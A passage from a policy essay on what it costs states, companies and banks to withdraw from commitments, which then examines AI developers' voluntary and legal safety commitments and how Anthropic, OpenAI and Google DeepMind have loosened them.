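Counting exits avoids both errors but doesn't measure cost. Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals over sixty years, compared with 32,021 ratifications, and the rate of withdrawal stayed level or fell slightly. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member. In some of these exits, a foreign ministry was clearing out dead treaties or replacing an old convention with a newer version. Helfer also left out treaties without an exit clause, so his figures would not include an exit like Germany's.

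Frequent withdrawal doesn't mark a government as unreliable. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington thesis, counts more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and finds that some of the states that withdrew most often, such as Canada and Sweden, are heavily committed to international cooperation. They also left a larger share of the treaties they had joined than other states did. States were less likely to leave security agreements than economic, labour or environmental ones. This could mean that leaving a security agreement has worse consequences, or that such agreements stay useful for longer.

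### What former partners do

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) gives the most careful estimate of what a country loses by leaving a treaty. It compares how the remaining members behaved towards a country after it left with how similar states that had never belonged did. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving simply gives a country a bad reputation, both groups should become warier.

Schmidt measured cooperation by counting the treaties a state ratified each year that the departing country had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States was four. He matched each remaining member with outsiders that had cooperated and traded with the departing country to a similar degree in the four years before it left.

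He identified 572 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when one state left a multilateral treaty that continued to bind others. One exit can encourage more, so he based his main results on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

Over the seven years after a country announced its withdrawal from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it, relative to countries outside the treaty. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. The outside countries' behaviour did not change. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would have made about 368 such ratifications in seven years. They made about 29 fewer, or a little over one per member.

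That is a real but modest loss, and few governments facing what they regarded as a serious threat would stay in a treaty to avoid it. The measure is also imprecise. A country joining a convention with a hundred members is rarely thinking about any one of them, and a partner that has lost trust might show it in ways Schmidt did not count, such as sharing less intelligence or demanding stricter inspections.

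Schmidt tested for drift. If relations had been souring anyway, the remaining members should have started ratifying less before the exit. He repeated the analysis as though each country had left two years earlier and found no significant drop. This makes drift an unlikely explanation for the main result, though it can't rule out a quarrel that began in the same year as the withdrawal and had a separate cause. The comparison also can't correct for the governments that stayed because leaving would have harmed them too much.

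His results apply most directly to lawful exits, since the timing matched the treaty's withdrawal clause in all but two of the 222 cases. He also left out treaties between two states, because the records seldom show which of them ended the agreement. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement differs on both points, as it had only two parties and Germany did not leave it lawfully. A sudden exit from a bilateral promise may well anger the other party more than a lawful exit from a multilateral treaty would.

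The finding that outsiders don't react fits poorly with the theory that a state has one general reputation. Under Guzman's model, we would expect at least some reaction from them. Schmidt's explanation is that states learn mainly from what others have done to them, and that members also have to live with the practical consequences of the exit. Downs and Jones might answer that outsiders have little reason to trust the withdrawing state less, because their own agreements are not under the same pressures.

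France's withdrawal in 1966 illustrates the difference. President Charles de Gaulle left the agreement that governed allied troops on each other's soil and told the Americans to remove theirs from France. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, asked whether that included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson had ordered officials to avoid reprisals, but some American and West German negotiators still pressed for extra concessions to punish France. The Soviet ambassador said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression pact with France. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France until about 1970, but their cooperation with France had returned to its earlier level by 1972.

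### Leaving international organisations

Membership of an international organisation is a broader commitment than most treaties, since members pay dues and vote on what it does. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year. About half of the states that left eventually rejoined.

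The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and its third withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. An organisation that keeps readmitting a large contributor can't threaten it with permanent exclusion. Downs and Jones found the same difficulty in any threat of endless punishment.

Many governments give notice because they want better terms. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, by the same two researchers, attributes two thirds of withdrawals to a desire to negotiate change. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other. It obtained lower costs, especially in relation to China, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. Giving notice can therefore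 bring gains as well as losses, provided the other members would rather make concessions than lose a member.

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links leaving international organisations to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states sign fewer treaties with them. But the paper finds that the material losses from leaving economic organisations were limited on average.

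They had expected this, partly because governments tend to leave when leaving will do them little harm, and can often replace what they lose with other arrangements. The small material losses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a government that left at a bad moment. The objection about drift also applies to the decline in ratings, since the two researchers find that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining and their policies have moved away from those of other members. A risk analyst might lower such a country's rating even if it stayed.

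The effect on ratings seems to conflict with Schmidt's finding that outsiders don't react. The results may differ because analysts are paid to look for warning signs about a country, while most foreign ministries have no reason to think about a treaty they never joined.

### Defaulting on debts

Government borrowing gives a more exact measure of the cost of going back on a promise, because every day lenders put a price on a government's promise to repay. A default is a breach rather than a withdrawal, but lenders know whether they were harmed and how much they lost, and they can charge more interest next time.

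In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz studied three centuries of government borrowing. He theorizes that investors are cautious with new borrowers at first and revise their view as a borrower's record grows. Their opinion of a government rises or falls when it does something they did not expect. Guzman's model of reputation is very similar.

The cost of a default is hard to separate from the economic trouble that often accompanies it, since lenders may charge a defaulter more because its economy is weak. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, examined defaults from 1820 to 2004 and found a surprisingly weak link with economic output. Some governments stopped paying when their economies were doing well, and others kept paying through severe shocks. Lenders therefore have reason to treat a default as information about a government's willingness to pay,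 which is distinct from its ability to pay.

In work described in an IMF article (2015), researchers tried to isolate the part of a government's interest rate that is due only to its history of default, after allowing for factors such as its debt and growth. They found that this premium was larger and lasted longer than earlier work had suggested, and concluded that it could explain why governments generally try so hard to avoid default. Governments that leave an arms treaty face no penalty as automatic or immediate when they negotiate the next one.

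### What happens when companies miss their targets

Most promises companies make to the public are voluntary, and the people who benefit from them usually have no contract to enforce. Climate targets are the best-studied example. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental data.

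By the deadline, 633 companies had met their targets and 88 had reported failure. The other 320 had stopped mentioning theirs. Some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But of the 320 companies, 63% of those whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate would have missed their targets. Only 15% of the 320 stopped mentioning their targets in 2020 itself, so the pandemic explains few of these cases.

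The researchers found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. All three of those companies had admitted in their own reports that they missed the target. The researchers also found reports from 78 of the companies that missed their targets. Of these, 26 acknowledged the result and only 16 used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the news, and neither environmental ratings nor the tone of press coverage worsened significantly. With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small market penalty, but there was clearly no large and general one. When the same companies first announced their targets, their environmental ratings and press coverage had improved. Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch", since a company can get credit for announcing a target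 and face no penalty for failing to meet it.

In the repeated game's terms, R was close to zero for the average company. The exceptions were Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose failures made headlines. Between the day before the article and ten days after it, their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% respectively, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. Both also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and other news could have moved their shares in that time, but these cases suggest that investors may care about a missed target if they hear about it.

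Companies in countries with mandatory environmental reporting were less likely to achieve their targets and more likely to stop reporting on them. The researchers suggest that companies under pressure may find it less damaging to go silent about a target than to admit missing it, though they also allow that companies elsewhere may be claiming successes they did not earn. Companies whose emissions the press covered heavily were more likely to achieve their targets. The attention may have helped, or companies with better records may attract more coverage.

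Some climate promises are more costly to make. In a later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu used AI to identify 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall after them. Prices fell further when the company gave more credible details, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected those companies to spend money on the cuts, so the fall in share price was much like one of Fearon's sunk costs.

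### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies can also make promises together, which should make leaving more noticeable. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under UN sponsorship, promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

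Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, and the five other largest American banks had followed by early January. Large Canadian banks left next, then HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the summer. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to close it.

The banks had legal as well as political worries about membership. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged it broke competition law. A bank that kept its promise therefore risked an investigation or a lawsuit. Climate campaigners were disappointed when banks left, but they had no comparable way to retaliate.

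Some banks also left the alliance but kept their climate aims. A Sierra Club article, *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, reported that Wells Fargo had abandoned its own climate targets while the other five large American banks had kept theirs. The club, which campaigns on climate change, considered those targets too weak. In Singapore, three banks that had belonged to the alliance continued with their plans, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025). Each of these banks still had a promise but could now revise it alone and with less publicity.

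### Does one exit make the next one cheaper?

The banks left in an order that suggests contagion, though a shared fear could have produced much the same pattern. A simple example shows how the two can work together. Suppose an alliance has six members, and the first to leave suffers 6 units of harm from bad publicity. Each exit makes the next less newsworthy and reduces that harm by 1. Before counting the harm, the members would gain 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 by leaving. Nobody leaves, because even the largest gain is less than 6.

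A change of government now adds 1 to what each member would gain by leaving. The keenest member would gain 6.5 and lose 6, so it leaves. The loss from leaving then falls to 5, and the second member, which would gain 5.5, leaves too. Each departure reduces the loss for the members that remain, and soon all six have left. If the loss had stayed at 6 for everyone, only the first would have left.

Alliances can respond to departures by making membership less demanding. The banking alliance loosened its rules early in 2025, but members kept leaving. A similar group for investment companies, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, its largest member, left. By October it had stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported. A group that loosens its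 requirements can survive, but outsiders can then infer less about a company from its membership.

When one state leaves an international organisation, others usually do not follow. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals concern one country's complaint about one organisation, though others are more likely to follow if an economically or politically powerful member leaves. After Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012, eight more states left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. The researchers caution that some clusters of withdrawals have a common cause. Several countries left the International Whaling Commission, for example, because they all disliked its ban on commercial whaling.

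An exit that goes badly can discourage others, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that governments watch what happens to the first state to leave. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias argues that American withdrawals are unlikely to set off a cascade of others because public support for cooperation elsewhere largely survives them. Governments also have reasons to stay that the banks lacked, since a bank could leave the alliance immediately and keep lending as before. Most international organisations require six months' to a year's notice, which gives the other members time to bargain, and a state that leaves gives up its vote on rules that may still affect it.

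### When leaving is expensive

Schmidt finds a larger drop in cooperation when a major power leaves a treaty, when the treaty has at least 20 members, and when it is an organisation's founding charter. These exits attract more attention, but they also tend to matter more in other ways, so he can't attribute the whole difference to publicity.

Withdrawal also does more damage to later cooperation when it harms specific parties. Schmidt separates economic and security treaties, where the remaining members bear most of the loss, from human rights and environmental treaties, where the harm falls on the departing state's own people or is spread across the world. After an exit of either kind, members joined fewer treaties of the same kind with the state that had left. But only exits from economic and security treaties markedly reduced cooperation in other fields. This wider effect weakened when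 he excluded treaties that belonged to both groups. Only nine of his 222 exits involved security treaties, so the result is better evidence about trade than about arms.

An injured party still needs some way to retaliate. German government bonds in the later 1930s offer an unusually clear comparison, because the same borrower owed money to creditors in several countries. *Selective Default Expectations*, a study of those bonds, finds that investors expected Germany to pay British creditors before creditors on the continent. Germany depended on raw materials from the British Empire and on London's banks, so Britain could do it a great deal of economic damage, and investors evidently thought this threat would lead Hitler's government to keep its promises to British creditors.

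The five governments that withdrew from the landmine convention received plenty of publicity, but no injured party had the power to respond, and they faced little beyond criticism. Japan's exit from the Washington treaty freed a much stronger rival to build warships. Publicity therefore seems to matter mostly because it reaches people with both a reason and the means to respond, such as Kraft Heinz's shareholders.

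The party that withdraws from a commitment often controls how much publicity the withdrawal gets. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it, which would encourage other companies to hide theirs. An outside organization can make the withdrawal public instead. Until February 2023, the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, silently deleted companies from its public list when they failed to follow through on a commitment. It now keeps them on the list and marks the commitment as removed.

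## What have AI developers promised, and what allows them to leave?

AI developers have made safety promises to the White House, at an international summit and to the public, and California, New York and the European Union have made some of those promises legal duties. In almost every case, a developer can withdraw without anyone's permission. Where penalties exist, they apply to breaking a promise that is still in force, so a developer can usually avoid them by rewriting the promise first.

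| Promise | Main duty | How long it lasts | How a developer can leave | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Test new models, protect their weights, report on them | Until equivalent regulation | No stated procedure | None stated; possible action for deception |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Set danger thresholds and stay below them | No end date | Change approach and explain why in public | None |
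| Pre-release testing (2026) | Give the government early access | Not public | Participation is voluntary | None stated |
| White House Accord (2026) | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No end date | No stated procedure | None |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Apply safeguards when a model reaches a threshold | Until the next version | Publish a new version | None in the frameworks |
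| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Since January 2026 | Rewrite the framework, publish it with reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | From January 2027 | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Adopt a framework and follow it | While the developer remains a signatory | Leave the Code, but the AI Act still applies | Under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

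### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies joined over the next year. In the text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have internal and outside experts attack each major new model to find its dangers, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to publish reports on what their models could do and where they failed. Some of the other commitments are looser. For example, the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another.

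The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not specify whose regulations. A developer could argue that laws in California and Europe have already ended its commitments on testing and reporting, though California's law does not replace the commitment to research bias. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not end the companies' commitments.

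The commitments also leave unclear which models they cover. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means the frontier as it moves, a company whose new model is slightly weaker than its leading rival's has no duty under this text to test it. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every important model since then. The text lists GPT-4 and other models of the time as examples, which favours the July 2023 reading, but a company that wanted to do less could defend the other.

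The commitments contain no penalty, but American consumer law might supply one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as such a practice. This threat applies mainly to secret breaches, because a company deceives people if it falsely claims to test its models, but not if it announces that it will stop. Even for deception, the commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

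The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further on paper. The signatories included Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 that set thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in 2026, but many more companies made it.

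Each company, however, sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they tell the public and give reasons. A developer that raises a threshold and explains why has therefore arguably kept its word. A developer that abolished its thresholds would be in breach, but the commitments created no body to rule on breaches or act on them.

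### Testing before release

In May 2026 several companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models. Officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a more formal scheme.

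Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so giving the government two days would still comply with the order.

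Every step is optional. The order expressly states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, and a developer can leave by not submitting its next model. Developers might have agreed to more in the detailed framework, but the public can't check. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources said that the framework apparently omits models whose weights anyone can download, and that companies should submit models nearly ready for launch. During the review, a developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model.

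Secrecy makes this promise unusually hard for outsiders to rely on. If a developer stopped submitting models, rivals and the public might not find out, and even if they did, they could not tell whether it had broken a rule. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

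Leaving might still harm a developer, because the government has other ways to put pressure on it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and released it widely only in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

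The White House denies this. When Trump signed the order, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be government overreach, according to Newsday (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of the administration, still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both episodes also predate the August framework, so neither shows what happens to a developer that joins it and then leaves.

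They do show that the government can stop a release, and OpenAI had good reason to notice. But this power has little to do with the promise. The government could restrict the models of a developer that had kept every commitment, and do nothing when a developer it liked abandoned its own. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also worried about this, saying in an interview that the government could "weaponize" its discretion against companies it was clashing with, Newsday reported. In repeated-game terms, leaving may carry a large penalty, but nobody can estimate it in advance, and a developer can't avoid it just by keeping its word.

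### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the text, each company is to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

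1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

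The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

Published accounts of the Accord mention no end date, exit clause or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, but that they were committed to them "regardless of whether this is required". So, unlike the 2023 commitments, this promise doesn't expire when regulation arrives. The reported terms also don't release one company if another stops complying. In this respect the Accord resembles Germany's promise to keep to 35% "in all circumstances", and it is just as easy to abandon.

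The Accord is also the closest thing to a promise among rivals, since six competitors signed the same page in front of one another. Each now has some standing to complain if another drops out, and can do so at the regular meetings. But a company that leaves gains little at its rivals' expense, because the Accord doesn't limit anyone's training or releases. It requires certain people to check a developer's models and someone to fix the problems, but it doesn't define a level of danger at which the developer has to stop. If the auditor and the company disagree about whether a problem is fixed, the company decides.

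It is unclear how much the signatories gave up. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that they had already adopted several of the practices. By Guzman's reasoning, keeping those parts of the promise will earn them little trust. The outside auditor could be an exception, if it has full access and the company lets it publish its findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

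The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some that it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

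These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, because it either has or hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, whereas a pledge to "implement robust controls" could take any amount of time to fulfil. However, companies have to announce only the timetable, so outsiders may have to take their word for the rest. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

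### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers' own frameworks are promises to the public, but some contain terms about competitors. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it, and at the "Critical" level it needs them during development as well. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

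OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, they gain little from a second model offering the same help, and OpenAI's safeguards mostly inconvenience its honest users. But the two models may not be equally useful to a criminal, and the rival might withdraw or fix its model. Several developers might also each decide that they were adding little to the danger, when together they had made it much larger.

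The clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards by requiring them to stay above its rival's, but that limit depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a rival at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2, provided it still judged that it was not adding meaningfully to the danger. If every developer had this clause and all of them were at 9, none would have grounds to lower its safeguards first. A decline can start with one careless developer, or with two careful ones that each underestimate the other's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

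Unlike Germany's plea of changed circumstances, the clause depends on a condition that OpenAI stated in advance. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition has been met, as Germany did under the submarine clause, and it must acknowledge the change but doesn't have to discuss it with anyone first.

Google DeepMind included a condition in version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar measures. This condition gave Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause because it did not require a rival to have released a dangerous model, or Google to stay safer than that rival.

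That wording dates from two versions ago, and frequent revision itself lets a developer leave a commitment. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. An outside analysis of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), considers it an improvement overall, with a stricter security standard, but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement and has little external accountability. The analysis also notes that Google published this version without a press release, unlike the first three. A later version could weaken the rules with as little publicity.

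### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about compliance and protects safety staff who report violations.

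A developer in California can therefore no longer treat its published framework as only a statement of intent. This addresses secret breaches, but the developer still writes the framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of weights, but does not set how strict any of them should be. The developer can also rewrite the framework at any time, though if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

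The developer can act first and explain afterwards, so those 30 days don't serve as a notice period. Suppose its framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model until the weights are secure against organised criminals. On 1 March a rival releases such a model. The developer's board deletes the rule on 2 March, and the developer releases its own model on 3 March. It publishes the new framework on 1 April, giving competition as the reason for the change.

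SB 53 probably allows this. But a court might hold that the old rule binds the developer until it publishes the new one, and a developer that kept advertising the old rule in the meantime could be making a misleading statement. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing the new rule on the day it released the model. The law requires a justification but not a good one, so the attorney general could not sue merely because the reason was weak.

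New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature had first passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that duty, which a developer could not have escaped by editing its own framework. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* counts a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, as part of the same approach and argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments.

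The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are doing so. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code as committing signatories to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Signatories also promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they define themselves.

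A signatory that changes its framework has to record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. This deadline is shorter than California's, but in both cases the disclosure comes after the decision. The public may see only a summary of the text the office receives. A developer can also leave the Code or never sign it. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds companies outside the Code, and they have to show the Commission another way of meeting their duties.

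Unlike the other arrangements, European law therefore imposes a duty that a developer's board cannot amend. The duty is general, and the Commission would have to prove that a particular change to a framework left risks inadequately controlled. But since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with about $1 million for one violation in California.

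Even a large fine applies only to promises that the law covers, and developers can choose which document to put each promise in. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for the Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said it would update it as its processes and the regulations changed. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a court treated only the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that OpenAI has to follow, California could punish a breach of it, but could act on the additional practices in the Preparedness Framework only if OpenAI had made misleading statements about them.

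## What happened when AI developers dropped their commitments?

No law obliged Anthropic to keep its pause commitment, so when the company dropped it in February 2026, any damage to the company had to come from people who had relied on the promise or who now trusted the company less. Many of them complained, and one Anthropic employee publicly accepted part of the complaint. But there is no good evidence that Anthropic lost customers, money or staff because of the change. Google seems to have lost just as little by removing a pledge on weapons. OpenAI, which reportedly failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them, lost many of those researchers.

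### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic tried to ensure that it would notice a dangerous model before it finished training it. It promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 100 units. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come at 396, when Anthropic could still stop in time.

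If a test gave a warning and the next set of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and study the model. It could resume when the safeguards were ready, or sooner if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and told readers to expect "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

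Under the narrow emergency exception, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could. A footnote covered the more ordinary case of rivals already selling dangerous models. Even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom.

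### How the promise loosened

In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the pause but put other steps ahead of it. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would take the model out of use or delete its weights, and would not train an equally capable model until the required security was ready. The wording was stricter in one respect than in 2023, when Anthropic had promised only to consider deleting weights, but the company expected that it would rarely have to go that far.

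The second version also contained the wider exception, which applied if rivals passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the wording Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It had rejected almost exactly this reasoning in the 2023 footnote. If it used the exception, the company would have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

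In 2025 Anthropic dropped one smaller promise and weakened another. It had said in 2023 that it would define the tests for its fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels. In May it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that those who could did not much affect the risk. That same month it activated the third-level safeguards for the first time, meeting the standard it had just loosened. Anthropic recorded both changes in the policy's public changelog and had a respectable argument for each, so an outsider who judged them separately might not have objected to either.

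### What version 3.0 changed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The third-level safeguards stayed among the company's plans. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for help with weapons, and controls on who can use a model without those classifiers. The costlier safeguards, including security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing the weights, moved to the recommendations. Anthropic will argue for these but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

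Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that even for such a model, the detailed explanation is now only recommended.

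They describe the main change as a change in starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would have much the same effect if developers knew exactly what their rivals were doing. In practice they know little about one another's safeguards, and when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, it now stays with the weaker safeguards instead of the strict ones the old rule would have kept in place.

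Anthropic dropped more of its commitment than its own exception would have allowed. It fears having to pause while careless rivals carry on, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The exception in the 2024 text applied only once a rival had reached a threshold or come close, whereas Anthropic is now willing, as Mowshowitz points out, to reach one first. Karnofsky has said that keeping the old rule and using the exception when the time came would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to change at once because he thought the rule was already distorting the company's safety work.

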